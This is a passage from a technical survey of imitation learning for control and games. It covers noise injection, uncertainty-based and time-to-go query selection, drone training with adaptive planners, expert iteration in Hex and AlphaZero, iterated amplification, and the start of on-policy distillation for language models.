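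The method first estimates the shape of the noise, much as DART does, by comparing the policy's predicted chunks with the recorded ones. To set the size of the noise, it has to replace DART's guess $\alpha$ with a measurement. Running the policy freely from a recorded state would not work well, because the policy might pass an obstacle on the opposite side from the teacher, and the distance between the two paths would then be a poor measure of the policy's accuracy.

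Wang and Kantor instead run the policy in simulation while holding it near the recording. At each step they add some noise to the teacher's action and let the diffusion model remove it. With little noise, the result stays close to the teacher's action, and with more noise it moves towards the policy's own. They measure how far the robot settles from the recorded path at 13 noise strengths, discard runs that diverge, and fit the curve

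$$x=\frac{Wv}{v+r(1-v)}.$$

Here $x$ is the deviation, $v$ is the policy's share of control and $r$ is a fitted constant. At $v=1$ the policy has full control, so $W$ estimates its unaided error. The method scales the noise to match $W$. It labels each disturbed state with a smooth path back to the recording, so it doesn't need to query the planner again.

The table gives success rates for a simulated three-joint arm moving through narrow gaps. Behaviour cloning alone reached 68.0%. The unit for fixed noise is the median movement of a joint in one step.

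| Added to the interventions | Round 1 | Round 3 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 79.9% | 83.3% | 87.3% |
| Fixed noise, level 2 | 81.9% | 85.1% | 89.1% |
| Fixed noise, level 4 | 82.7% | 86.3% | 89.2% |
| Fixed noise, level 16 | 83.2% | 83.8% | 84.8% |
| Calibrated noise | 82.0% | 86.5% | 89.3% |

The calibrated noise added 2.8 percentage points on average over the five rounds and did as well as the best fixed level. The best fixed level fell from between 8 and 16 in the first round to between 2 and 4 by the fourth, which supports DART's premise that the noise should match the policy's errors. But a fixed level of 4 was nearly as good in every round, so the main benefit of calibration is not having to try several levels.

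In a more realistic simulation, a robot arm with a camera reached for a lever in an engine room. After one round, the success rate was 68.8% with calibrated noise and 57.4% with interventions alone. After two rounds, the rates were 63.4% and 58.1%. The size of this gain is uncertain because each method had only three training runs and the standard errors were 4 to 6 points. The disturbed examples kept the original camera image and changed only the joint positions, so the image and positions no longer matched. ALVINN's program had avoided this mismatch by shifting the image.

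### What each method has to know

| Method | Required knowledge | Simulator | Extra planner queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted images | Camera geometry and a rule for correcting labels | No | None |
| Fixed noise | A suitable noise level | Optional | One per step of each noisy rollout |
| DART | The policy's errors and a guess at their final size | Optional | One per step, over several rounds |
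| Tube samples | A linear model and a bound on disturbances | Optional | None |
| Policy-Calibrated DAgger | A diffusion policy and a way to connect nearby states | Yes, able to start from recorded states | None beyond the interventions |

For a linear MPC planner with a reliable disturbance bound, tube samples make the best use of each query. If the model is strongly nonlinear, a tube is harder to compute, and noise injection is simpler because it needs only a planner that can recover from small disturbances. However, random actions can be dangerous on real hardware, particularly near obstacles. The labels in Policy-Calibrated DAgger are also less reliable near obstacles, because a direct path back to the recording may hit something if the disturbed state is far from the recording.

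All these methods mainly add states near those already recorded, which suits small continuous errors better than wrong choices between discrete actions. In chess, an engineer can make random moves rarer but not smaller. For discrete actions, DART replaces the planner's move as often as the policy disagrees with the planner, choosing among the alternatives with equal probability. But most random moves are obvious blunders, while a trained policy's mistakes tend to be plausible moves, so the two lead to different positions. Drawing the replacement moves from the policy's probabilities would match its mistakes better, but those probabilities change with every round of training, so the engineer would have to keep collecting new data, as in data aggregation.

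## Choosing which states to ask the planner about

Data aggregation sends the planner every state that the policy reaches, including many where the policy already chooses the planner's action. With a slow planner, these wasted queries can take up most of the computing time. Suppose a query takes 114 milliseconds and only one visited state in ten yields a label the policy can learn from. Labelling every state then takes 1,140 milliseconds of planner time per useful label. If a test that takes 8 milliseconds per state perfectly identified the useful states, each useful label would take 80 milliseconds of testing and 114 of planning. Real tests are imperfect, and they differ mainly in what they measure.

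### Disagreement between networks

A common test looks for states where the policy is uncertain. A single network outputs an action whether or not it has seen similar states, so the engineer trains $K$ networks on the same data from different random weights. Near the recorded states they agree, because they have all fitted the same labels. Further away, nothing in the data holds them together. Their mean action and their disagreement in state $s$ are

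$$\bar a(s)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k(s),\qquad \sigma^2(s)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lVert\pi_k(s)-\bar a(s)\rVert^2 .$$

The policy carries out $\bar a(s)$, and the engineer queries the planner only where $\sigma^2(s)$ exceeds a threshold. If three networks steer 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1 degrees to the left, the variance is 0.007. If one steers 3 degrees right and the others steer 1 and 5 degrees left, the variance is 10.7.

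Monte Carlo dropout gets a similar measure from one network. Dropout switches off a random share of the network's units at each training update. If the engineer leaves it on after training, each pass through the network gives a slightly different action, and the spread over 20 or so passes serves as the variance. *DropoutDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2017) used this spread to judge when an unfinished policy could safely act. *EnsembleDAgger* (2018), by the same researchers, switched to ensembles. When they fitted a curve through eight points, the ensemble's uncertainty looked more like that of a Gaussian process, their statistical reference, than dropout's did. The ensemble also took an eighth as many training epochs.

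EnsembleDAgger lets the policy act only if the variance is low and the policy's action is close to the planner's. To compare the two conditions on a simulated pendulum, Menda and colleagues set the thresholds so that each condition gave the policy control in the same share of states. With the variance condition, the policy acted in states near the labelled ones, while with the closeness condition it acted in scattered regions, some of them dangerous, where the two actions happened to match.

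But EnsembleDAgger saves no planner time. It decides whether the policy or the planner controls the system, but the planner still has to supply an action at every step, as *Efficient Active Imitation Learning with Random Network Distillation* (2024) points out. Checking the closeness condition requires the planner's action, so only the variance condition can screen states before a query. SafeDAgger avoids this problem by training a second network to predict whether the policy's action will be too far from the planner's.

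The variance threshold is also hard to choose, because nobody knows before training how far apart the networks' outputs will be. Kobayashi (2026), in *CubeDAgger*, therefore adds a term to the training loss that keeps the variance near a chosen level. Lee, Saigol and Theodorou (2018), in *Safe end-to-end imitation learning for model predictive control*, learn the threshold together with the policy. *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that calibrates thresholds on observed errors.

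### Are uncertain states better training data?

Cui, Isele and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertainty-Aware Data Aggregation for Deep Imitation Learning*, tested this with human drivers in a driving simulator. They scored uncertainty with 20 dropout passes per image and added data to a small starter set in several ways. The enlarged sets were all the same size, except for the full pool. The table shows how often the trained policies completed test drives through intersections.

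| Data added to the starter set | Success, training town | Success, new town |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 24% |
| Random choice from a pool of recordings | 52% | 34% |
| Most uncertain recordings in the pool | 68% | 51% |
| The full pool | 55% | 40% |
| New driving, random switches between person and policy | 58% | 44% |
| New driving with random noise | 73% | 51% |
| New driving, person takes over when uncertainty is high | 74% | 61% |

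Training on only the most uncertain recordings worked better than training on the full pool that contained them. Cui and colleagues suspect that the pool mixed different driving styles, which would make extra data harmful. The new recordings give weaker evidence for choosing by uncertainty, since random noise did almost as well in the training town. In those recordings, uncertainty determined only who drove, and every visited state was labeled.

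### Uncertainty and harm

A policy can be uncertain in states where mistakes don't matter. In an empty car park, the steering angles from a set of networks may differ by five degrees, and any of them will do. Beside a ditch, the angles may differ by only half a degree, which could be enough to put a wheel over the edge. A variance threshold would select the car park for the planner to label before the ditch.

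The networks can also agree on a bad action. If the planner sometimes passes an obstacle on the left and sometimes on the right, training with squared error pushes every network toward the average, which is straight ahead. The variance can therefore be lowest where the policy is sure to crash. EnsembleDAgger assumes that the planner mostly chooses one action per state.

Menda and colleagues name another limit, "the conflation of safety and familiarity". A robot that has to pass through a narrow doorway in every run has plenty of recordings from the doorway, so its networks output similar actions there, but a small error still makes the robot hit the frame.

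De Baecke and colleagues similarly object that uncertainty is an indirect measure and that estimates of it can be overconfident. They also object that it gives equal errors the same weight even if the system is far more sensitive to one of them, and gives an error that the next action corrects as much weight as one that makes the system unstable. They apply the same criticism to STRIDE, a method that selects states by the distance between the policy's trajectory and the planner's. STRIDE also tests a grid of states, and the number of states in the grid grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

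The pool of candidate states also matters. In *active learning*, the learner chooses its own training examples. *Active Imitation Learning via Reduction to I.I.D. Active Learning* (2012) found that ordinary active learning, applied directly to imitation, tends to ask about states that the teacher rarely or never visits. For example, networks trained on chess games would disagree strongly about a board with nine queens on each side, but the planner's answer would be useless. Drawing candidates from the policy's own rollouts avoids most such questions.

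Another criterion, from theory, is how narrowly the teacher prefers its chosen action to the alternatives. *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (2023) bounds the number of queries in terms of the steps at which this margin is small, which are the hardest choices to learn. For a planner, however, a small margin often means that two actions are almost equally good, so it hardly matters which one the policy takes.

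### The Furuta pendulum and its planner

De Baecke and colleagues' method, self-informed sampling, selects states by a signal much more closely related to harm. They tested it on a Furuta pendulum, a rod that hangs from the end of a horizontal arm. A motor turns the arm, and the controller has to swing the rod up and balance it by moving only the arm. The state consists of the angles and angular speeds of the arm and rod, and the action is the arm's acceleration.

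The planner looks ahead 60 steps of 0.03 seconds, or 1.8 seconds, and each plan must end exactly at the target. It penalises distance from the target with a weight that grows by 28% per planned step, which favours arriving as early as possible. The problem is nonconvex, and the solver needs a good first guess to converge, so the program keeps a growing library of earlier solutions and starts from nearby ones. Even so, the average solve takes almost four times as long as the 30 milliseconds between planned actions.

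The fastest motion tends to use full acceleration in one direction, then switch to full acceleration in the other. A smooth network needs dense data around these switches to copy them accurately, so the planner has to label more states.

### A countdown as the test

The network has two outputs, the action and the time-to-go. If $s_0,s_1,\dots$ are the states in the planner's solution from $s$, the time-to-go is

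$$\tau(s)=\Delta t\cdot\min\{k:\lVert s_k-s_{\text{target}}\rVert\le\xi\},$$

where $\Delta t$ is 0.03 seconds and $\xi$ is a small tolerance. Each plan supplies this number at no extra cost.

On a fastest route, the time-to-go falls by 0.03 seconds per step. Suppose the network predicts 1.20, 1.17 and 1.14 seconds in three successive states, and then 1.41 instead of 1.11. The last action has apparently cost 0.30 seconds. In general, the delay is

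$$d_t=\tau(s_{t+1})+\Delta t-\tau(s_t).$$

If the time-to-go were exact, $d_t$ would be the time lost by taking the policy's action once and then handing over to a perfect planner. The recoverability bound sums this same quantity over a rollout, with time as the cost function. If an action differs from the planner's but doesn't slow the pendulum, the time-to-go still counts down normally. Computing $d_t$ requires no planner query.

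The predictions are noisy, so the method ignores short deviations and isolated jumps as long as the overall countdown continues. It flags places where the prediction stalls, rises or moves to a different countdown. The mistake may have come slightly earlier, so the states just before a flag are also candidates. The method then samples from the candidates, favouring states that are close to a flag, early in a rollout or in the rollouts with the worst countdowns. It favours early states because errors there affect the rest of the rollout.

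The network's only inputs are the current and target states, so it can't pass the test by subtracting 0.03 from its previous prediction. A long, steady countdown is therefore unlikely unless the predictions and actions are roughly right throughout the rollout. The test is worse at detecting bad labels. If the planner has found only a slow way up from some region, the network learns the slow actions and the matching time-to-go, so the countdown runs smoothly and triggers no query.

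### The labelling bill

Training began with 15,601 data points laid out on a grid. Over the next 1,441 rounds, the method added 1,189,320 labelled states. Each solve returns a plan of 60 steps, and each step can serve as a training example. On that basis, the added labels took 19,822 solves, or about 38 minutes at the average of 114 milliseconds per solve. A separate solve for each label would have taken about 38 hours.

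The lower figure applies. Each round added at most 15 trajectories, or 900 data points at 60 per trajectory. Even at the worst-case 733 milliseconds each, the solves would have taken about four hours in total.

Using the whole plan works well here because the plan reaches the target. The rest of a fastest route is still the fastest from any point along it, so the thirtieth planned action should be close to what the planner would choose if it replanned from there. A planner with a short look-ahead revises its later actions more often, which makes them worse labels. When whole plans serve as training data, the main choice is where each plan starts. Zelch, Peters and von Stryk (2023), in *Start State Selection for Control Policy Learning from Optimal Trajectories*, call careful selection of the start states essential to good learning.

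Successive states on a plan are very similar, so De Baecke and colleagues filtered out redundant examples and kept 708,312, about 60% of those added. They also reduced the effect of conflicting labels by giving less weight to examples with a longer time-to-go than their neighbours. More rollouts failed without these weights.

Network training probably took longer than the planning. Each round made 70 passes over the data in batches of 4,096. If the filtered dataset grew steadily to its final size, training would require nearly nine million updates, or about two and a half hours at one millisecond each. Choosing fewer states therefore saved both planning time and training time in later rounds.

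### How well the copy worked

De Baecke and colleagues compared self-informed sampling with plain data aggregation, which sampled visited states uniformly, and with Monte Carlo dropout using 20 passes, keeping the rest of the training procedure the same. Self-informed sampling reached a comparable failure rate in about a third of the time and with less than half the data. This result comes from only one system, with four state variables and a planner that minimizes time. For other objectives, a network could predict the remaining objective value, which should fall at each step by that step's contribution, but the study did not test this.

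The finished network and the planner then each controlled the simulated pendulum from 1,000 random starting states, with 3.6 seconds to reach the target. Both succeeded from 91.5% of the starts, only the network from 4.2%, and only the planner from 4.3%, giving overall success rates of 95.7% for the network and 95.8% for the planner. The three shares add up to 100%, so the target was reachable from every start, and the planner's failures must have come from the planner itself.

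The network took a median of 1.62 seconds to bring the pendulum to the target, compared with 1.35 for the planner. The network was faster in some runs, which shows that the planner did not always find the quickest route. De Baecke and colleagues suggest that more training or better handling of conflicting labels might close the gap.

The network needed a graphics card to compute an action in under a millisecond. On an ordinary processor it took up to 10.6 milliseconds, which still allows about 95 actions per second. For the real pendulum, the network ran on a laptop's graphics card at 250 actions per second. The pendulum swung up along nearly the same path as in simulation, but the control signal oscillated rapidly near the upright position because of sensor noise and differences between the model and the hardware.

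### Teachers that adapt to the student

Self-informed sampling runs the unfinished policy freely, which is harmless in a simulator. Two methods from 2015 and 2016 were designed for drones that a bad policy could destroy. They keep the planner in control throughout training but change its objective so that it visits states the policy is likely to reach.

Zhang, Kahn and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Control Policies for Autonomous Aerial Vehicles with MPC-Guided Policy Search*, choose a controller $p$ that minimises

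$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb E\left[\ell(s_t,a_t)-a_t^\top\mu_t+\nu_t\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(a_t\mid s_t)\,\Vert\,\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\big)\right].$$

The first term is the cost of the task. The last term penalises actions that the current policy $\pi_\theta$ would be unlikely to take, with strength $\nu_t$. The multiplier $\mu_t$ changes between rounds to close any remaining gap between the average actions of the planner and the policy. In each round, an offline optimiser computes a long trajectory from every starting position, and an MPC controller with a shorter look-ahead follows that trajectory. The policy then trains on these flights. It receives readings from laser rangefinders and motion sensors, while the planner also receives the drone's exact position.

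The tests used a simulated drone, and the planner had an inaccurate model of it. The table counts crashes during training and includes a comparison method that followed the offline solution without replanning in flight.

| Error in the planner's model | Cylinder, no replanning | Cylinder, full method | Hallway, no replanning | Hallway, full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Drone 3.3% heavier than expected | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
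| 8% speed error in two rotors | 46 | 0 | 76 | 0 |
| All parameters rounded to one digit | could not finish | 0 | could not finish | 0 |

With faulty rotors, the comparison method crashed in 13% of its 360 training flights around the cylinder and 63% of its 120 training flights in the hallway. Replanning prevented these crashes, but safer training did not always produce a better policy. After hallway training with faulty rotors, the full method's policy flew for an average of 28.5 seconds in a winding test hallway. A simpler version, which replanned with the original task cost, also had no training crashes, and its policy averaged 51.1 seconds.

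MPC-guided policy search has to restart the drone from exactly the same few positions in every round. Kahn, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *PLATO*, removed this requirement. At each step, their planner minimises

$$J_t(\pi\mid s_t)+\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(a\mid s_t)\,\Vert\,\pi_\theta(a\mid o_t)\big),$$

where $J_t$ is the expected cost from step $t$ onwards and $o_t$ is what the policy observes. The penalty covers only the current step, because the planner has no model of what the sensors will show later.

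For example, suppose a planner on its own would steer a car 2 degrees to the left, and the policy would steer 1 degree to the right. The planner instead chooses the steering angle $a$, with left positive, that minimizes $w(a-2)^2+\lambda(a+1)^2$, where $\lambda=1$ and $w$ measures how much a steering error matters. In the middle of a wide lane, where $w=0.5$, it goes straight. Beside a ditch, where $w=20$, it steers 1.9 degrees to the left. The planner therefore moves far toward the policy's action only where a steering error would do little harm.

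The compromise determines only where the drone flies. PLATO computes the label by solving a second problem without the penalty, so each labelled state takes two optimisations. With $\lambda=0$ the method is ordinary behaviour cloning, and as $\lambda$ grows it approaches data aggregation with the policy in full control. Kahn and colleagues start at zero and increase $\lambda$ until the planner's flying begins to get worse. A fairly broad range of $\lambda$ values worked.

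The extra cost provably grows only linearly with the horizon $T$ if the planner recovers quickly from mistakes and the divergence between planner and policy stays below about $1/T^2$. If both choose actions from normal distributions with equal spread and the horizon is 100, their mean actions may differ by only about 1.4% of a standard deviation. A planner held that close to a bad policy could hardly avoid the policy's crashes, so meeting the condition for the guarantee makes the method less safe.

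In simulated flights through a canyon and a forest, PLATO averaged less than one crash per two-minute round of training, about the same as the planner flying normally. Data aggregation crashed often once the policy did most of the flying, although a careful handover schedule reduced the number of crashes. When the drone moved from the canyon to the forest halfway through training, PLATO still averaged less than one crash, but the policies in data aggregation could not handle the change. Some versions of data aggregation eventually produced policies that flew about as long between crashes as PLATO's, but they learned more slowly.

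PLATO mainly helps by reducing damage to drones. When training takes place in simulation and planner time is the limit, its two planner solves per label are a disadvantage, and it runs them for every state, including those the policy already handles well.

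## Repeating the cycle in games and language models

Most of the methods described so far copy a planner that stays the same throughout training, so its weaknesses limit the policy. The Atari networks, for example, never learned to rescue divers because their planner did not look far enough ahead. But a tree search can also use the policy it has trained. If the policy suggests which moves to examine first, the search finds better moves in the same number of iterations, and the policy can then learn from those moves. Researchers have used this cycle to train game-playing programs that start from random play, and have proposed it for training models on questions too large for one person to answer.

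### Expert iteration in Hex

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, call the cycle expert iteration. Each round has three steps:

1. The current policy plays games against itself, and the program keeps one position from each game.
2. A tree search guided by the current policy labels each of these positions with its preferred moves.
3. A network trains on the labels and becomes the new policy, which guides the search in the next round.

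If the program kept the data from all earlier rounds and the search never changed, this would be DAgger.

The test game was Hex, in which two players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagons, each trying to connect two opposite edges. The first planner was an ordinary Monte Carlo tree search with random playouts and 10,000 iterations per move. One network was trained to predict the move the search chose, and another to predict the share of visits the search gave each move. Both failed to predict the search's move in about 47% of positions, but the network trained on visit shares was 50 Elo points stronger, probably because its wrong guesses were more often moves that the search rated almost as highly. Data aggregation with 300,000 more positions added another 120 points. The network then won 87 of 162 games against the search it had copied, without searching itself.

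Anthony and colleagues next used this network to guide the search, by adding a bonus of $w\,\pi(a\mid s)/(N(s,a)+1)$ to each move's UCT score. With $w=100$, their setting, a move to which the policy gives a probability of 30% starts with a bonus of 30, far more than its average result, which lies between 0 and 1. The bonus falls to 0.3 after 99 trials of the move and to 0.01 after 2,999. The search therefore starts with the moves the policy favors and relies more on their results as trials accumulate.

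The guided search won 97% of its games against the plain search, a gain of about 600 Elo points from one round. Evaluating the network halved the speed of the search, but the slowdown had little effect by comparison. Doubling the plain search's iterations gave it a win rate of only 56% against the original, a gain of about 40 points.

In later rounds, the network also predicted the winner from each position, and the search averaged this prediction with the results of its playouts. Policies from late in training comfortably beat earlier searches. The final search won 75.3% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a champion program with hand-written methods for discarding bad moves, when both used 10,000 iterations. It still won 59.3% when MoHex used ten times as many iterations. Planner queries took most of the computing time. The last stage alone labelled about 7.4 million positions, which would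 take one machine 26 days at 0.3 seconds per search, so the researchers spread the work over many machines.

### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

DeepMind developed the same idea independently for AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that started from random play and used no human games. Its network has two outputs, the move probabilities $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ and a value $v_\theta(s)$ between $-1$ and 1, which predicts the result of the game. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe the loop in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*:

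1. At every move of a game against itself, the program runs 1,600 search iterations. Each one follows the most promising moves to a position that is not yet in the tree, where the network's value replaces the playout.
2. The program chooses a move according to the visit counts. Random noise in the policy's suggestions at the root lets the search try moves that the policy would have ignored.
3. After the game, the program stores each position $s$ with the search's visit shares $p(a\mid s)$ and the result $z$, which is 1 if the player to move went on to win and $-1$ if not.
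4. The network trains on positions from the latest 500,000 games.
5. Every 1,000 training steps, the new network plays 400 games against the best one so far, both with search. If it wins more than 55% of them, it takes over and generates the next games, in batches of 25,000.

In step 1, the search follows the move with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a)+c_1\,\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)},$$

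and in step 4 the loss for one position is

$$\big(z-v_\theta(s)\big)^2-\sum_a p(a\mid s)\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)+c_2\lVert\theta\rVert^2 .$$

The first term of the loss trains the value on the game's actual winner, so the loop learns from something other than the search's own estimates. The middle term trains the policy on the search's choices, as in ordinary imitation, and the last term keeps the weights small. The constant $c_1$ sets how widely the search explores.

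A 55% win rate corresponds to about 35 Elo points. This is the minimum gain needed to replace the best network, not the average gain per round.

In a three-day run, the program played 4.9 million games, or about 200 batches. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to 0. For comparison, the researchers trained a network of the same design on human games. That network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught program beat it within a day. After a longer run of 40 days, the program's rating was 5,185 with search and 3,055 without, so it still played far better with search than with only the policy that had learned from the search.

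AlphaZero, the successor that also plays chess and the Japanese game shogi, drops the test in step 5 and updates a single network continually. Silver, Hubert and colleagues report in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) that AlphaZero overtook the chess program Stockfish after four hours of training and the shogi program Elmo in under two. Training was this fast because 5,000 of Google's first-generation AI chips generated the games while 64 second-generation chips trained the network.

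In expert iteration, the training positions come from games the policy plays itself, while in AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero they come from games in which the search chooses every move. Positions from the search's games suit a policy used mainly to guide further search. A policy that plays without search reaches different positions, so Miłosz and colleagues trained their chess network further on games played without search.

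### When search beats the policy

The loop depends on the search making better choices than the policy that guides it. Let $Q^\pi(s,a)$ be the expected result of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following policy $\pi$. A new policy $\pi'$ is at least as good as $\pi$ if, in every state,

$$\sum_a\pi'(a\mid s)\,Q^\pi(s,a)\ \ge\ \sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,Q^\pi(s,a).$$

Under this condition, following $\pi'$ for one step and then returning to $\pi$ is no worse than following $\pi$ from the start. The same is true at every later step, so following $\pi'$ throughout is also no worse. Oren, Vadocz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement*, point out that this guarantee needs exact values, while programs in practice have only estimates. A move whose value is overestimated by chance then looks better than it is, and the policy learns to prefer it.

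Their remedy gives less weight to uncertain estimates. It multiplies each move's estimated advantage over the current policy by $\tau^2/(\tau^2+\sigma^2)$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the estimate's error and $\tau^2$ is the variance of true advantages. Suppose $\tau^2=0.01$ and a search estimates one move's advantage at 0.10 with error variance 0.04, and another's at 0.06 with error variance 0.0025. The adjusted advantages are 0.020 and 0.048, so the second move ranks higher because its estimate is more reliable. Oren and colleagues report that this rule improved average performance across several learning methods, including a variant of AlphaZero on chess and small-board Go.

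A very short search can also make the policy worse. With 16 iterations and 80 legal moves, most moves get no visits, and training on the visit shares pushes their probabilities towards zero even if one of them is the best. According to *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026), AlphaZero doesn't guarantee improvement when the search budget is small, and a variant called Gumbel AlphaZero was designed to provide that guarantee. It draws a set of candidate moves at random, favouring those the policy rates highly, and repeatedly discards the worse half. With 16 candidates and 64 iterations, it could give each candidate one iteration, then the best eight two each, the best four four each and the last two eight each. Its training targets come from estimated values instead of visit counts, and the value network supplies estimates for moves the search did not try. *Deep Reinforcement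 Learning* (2026) notes that few variants of Monte Carlo tree search provably improve on the network's own policy.

Longer searches give better labels but fewer of them. In *Think Too Fast Nor Too Slow* (2020), programs with a fixed total training time did best with an intermediate amount of search per decision. On a simulated driving task, a policy trained on 128-iteration searches developed much like one trained on 32-iteration searches, but more slowly, because the program completed fewer runs.

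### The guarantee for one round

Sun, Gordon and colleagues (2018), in *Dual Policy Iteration*, work out how much a round can gain when the copying is imperfect too. They count costs, so a lower $J$ is better. If $\pi_n$ is the current policy, $\eta_n$ the planner that it guides and $\pi_{n+1}$ the policy trained on that planner, then

$$J(\pi_n)-J(\pi_{n+1})\ \ge\ \Delta_n(\alpha)+H\,|A_n|-H^2\beta\varepsilon .$$

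The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later costs count less, and $H=1/(1-\gamma)$ acts as the horizon. The gain from planning, $\Delta_n(\alpha)$, is how much the best planner within distance $\alpha$ of the policy outperforms that policy. $A_n$ measures how much the new policy improves on the planner's choices, one action at a time, in states that the old policy visits. The remaining term is a penalty for distribution shift, which arises because the new policy trains on the old policy's states but will visit different ones. The penalty grows with $\beta$, the limit on how far the policy may move in one round, and with $\varepsilon$, the largest change in cost that can result in any state from replacing the planner's action with the new policy's.

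For example, suppose $\gamma=0.99$, which gives a horizon of about 100 steps, and the planner's total cost is 5 lower than the policy's. With $\beta=0.01$ and $\varepsilon=0.02$, the penalty is 2, so the new policy's cost is at least 3 lower than the old one's. With $\beta=0.05$, the penalty rises to 10 and the bound no longer guarantees an improvement. Improving on the planner by the full $\varepsilon$ in every state would add only 2 to the planner's gain of 5.

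The bound assumes that the policy can at least match the planner on the old policy's states. A network that is too small may fail to do so, which reduces or cancels the gain. The planner must also stay close enough to the current policy that the policy can match it after one limited update. If the system's dynamics are unknown, the planner can use a learned model, which has to be accurate only around the current policy's states and actions. In simulated control tasks, a version with learned local models needed fewer rollouts than standard reinforcement learning, though each round took longer to compute.

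### When the search stops helping

If the planner is no better than the policy, $\Delta_n$ is zero. A loop that only copies the search's choices then cannot improve the policy, since the labels match what the policy already does. The method of Sun and colleagues can still improve it slowly, because it trains on the values of actions instead of copying choices. In this case it becomes conservative policy iteration, an older method that moves the policy in small steps towards the actions with the best estimated values.

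When the loop stops improving, its policy may not be the best one. Sun and colleagues prove that the policy is close to the best only under strong assumptions, including that training starts from states similar to those the best policy visits. Otherwise the search may be too short, or the value estimates may be wrong in the same way for the search and the policy.

If the search is worse than the policy, copying the search makes the policy worse. The 55% test in AlphaGo Zero protects against this by preventing a weaker network from generating data, but each test requires 400 games with full search. Anthony and colleagues left such tests out of their Hex program because the tests would have taken too much computation, and found that the program didn't need them.

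*AlphaMath Almost Zero* (2024) repeatedly trained a language model on solutions to mathematics problems that a tree search, guided by the same model, had found. The search solved more of the hard training problems in each round. The loop was nearing its limit by the third round, when overall accuracy on the test problems rose slightly but results on the easier ones got worse, so the researchers stopped there.

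### Iterated amplification

A game program can check its moves against who wins, but many important questions have no such test. A person comparing two plans for a city's public transport can't try both, and may be unable to take in all the details of either. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) propose a loop called iterated amplification for such questions.

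The slow teacher is a person assisted by several copies of the model. The person splits a question into smaller ones, such as what each plan will cost and which neighbourhoods it will serve badly, has the copies answer them, and combines the answers. The model then learns to give the combined answer directly. At first its answers are random, and it learns only what the person can answer unaided. Once it can answer simple questions, the person can use it to answer slightly harder ones, which it then learns to answer directly. If each question splits into five and the process goes four levels deep, the final model approximates the work of $5^4=625$ people answering the smallest questions, plus those who combine the answers.

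Christiano and colleagues see this as expert iteration without an external objective. The only standard for a good answer is how the person splits questions and combines the replies. To save the person's time, a second model learns to imitate these steps and produces most of the training data.

In the experiments, a short program took the person's place, and the model answered questions about five kinds of puzzle.

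| Task | Question | How the program splits it | Calls to the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated shuffle | Where is an item after up to 63 identical shuffles? | Ask about half the shuffles, twice | 7,000 |
| Linked definitions | What is the value of a variable? | Ask for the two variables that define it | 6,000 |
| Wildcard sum | What do all entries matching a pattern add up to? | Fill one gap with 0, then with 1, and add | 10,000 |
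| Shortest path | How far apart are two points in a network? | Find the first point on the way and ask again from there | 24,000 |
| Tree labels | Which label belongs to the tree containing a point? | Find a point nearer the label and ask again | 20,000 |

The model learned all five tasks almost as quickly as an identical model trained on the correct answers. Training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples, whereas amplification took at most 24,000 calls to the program, because splitting a question is much simpler than solving it. Generating the labels roughly doubled the computation per question.

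These results show that the training can be stable without an outside objective, but Christiano and colleagues leave open whether people can split difficult real questions in a useful way. The training questions also have to include all the smaller questions that splitting produces, which was easy to arrange for puzzles.

### Whether copying errors build up

An obvious objection to amplification is that each level of answers rests on imperfect copies of the level below. Suppose every question needs two correct answers from the level below, and copying adds an error rate of $c$ at each level. If no errors cancel, the error rate is at most about

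$$e_d=2e_{d-1}+c=(2^d-1)\,c .$$

With $c=0.1\%$, this bound is 3.1% after five levels, the depth needed for 32 to 63 shuffles. After ten levels it exceeds 100% and so guarantees nothing.

Christiano and colleagues observed this effect. For the repeated shuffle, the amplified teacher at each level was slightly less accurate than the model at the level below, and the model was always less accurate than the teacher it copied. But the drop in accuracy per level was small, and further training can shrink it. The model trains on all levels at once, so as it gets better at simple questions, the labels for harder ones improve too. A chain of separately trained models, each frozen before the next one starts training, would keep its early errors.

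The teacher can also check the answers. In the shortest-path task, the program tests whether the proposed next point is a neighbour and returns a question mark if the replies are inconsistent. Repeating a question and taking the majority answer also helps if the errors are independent. If each of three answers is wrong 1% of the time, the majority is wrong about 0.03% of the time.

Copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes, though, and a majority vote doesn't remove a mistake they all share. In Go, a position that the whole system misjudges eventually leads to lost games, which correct the value estimates. Amplification has no such results to learn from, so a shared error can persist unless the person notices it. The puzzles don't test this well, because the program that split the questions never made a mistake. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020)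 describes an extension in which the person, with the model's help, also inspects the model during training. This adds a check on how the model works, but the person's assistants are still copies of the model being inspected.

### On-policy distillation of language models

For a language model, each token (a word or part of a word) is an action, and the state is the text so far. An answer of 1,000 tokens is therefore a rollout with a horizon of 1,000. A small model is usually trained on a stronger or slower-reasoning one by behaviour cloning. The teacher writes answers, and the student learns to predict each token from the teacher's preceding text. In use, the student continues its own text instead. If it miscopies a number in the third line of a calculation, the remaining lines follow from a mistake that the teacher never made, and the student has seen no examples of how to notice and correct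 it.

On-policy distillation applies DAgger's principle to text. The student writes an answer $y$ to a question $x$, and the teacher $\pi^\star$ computes how likely it would have been to write each token at that point. A common loss is

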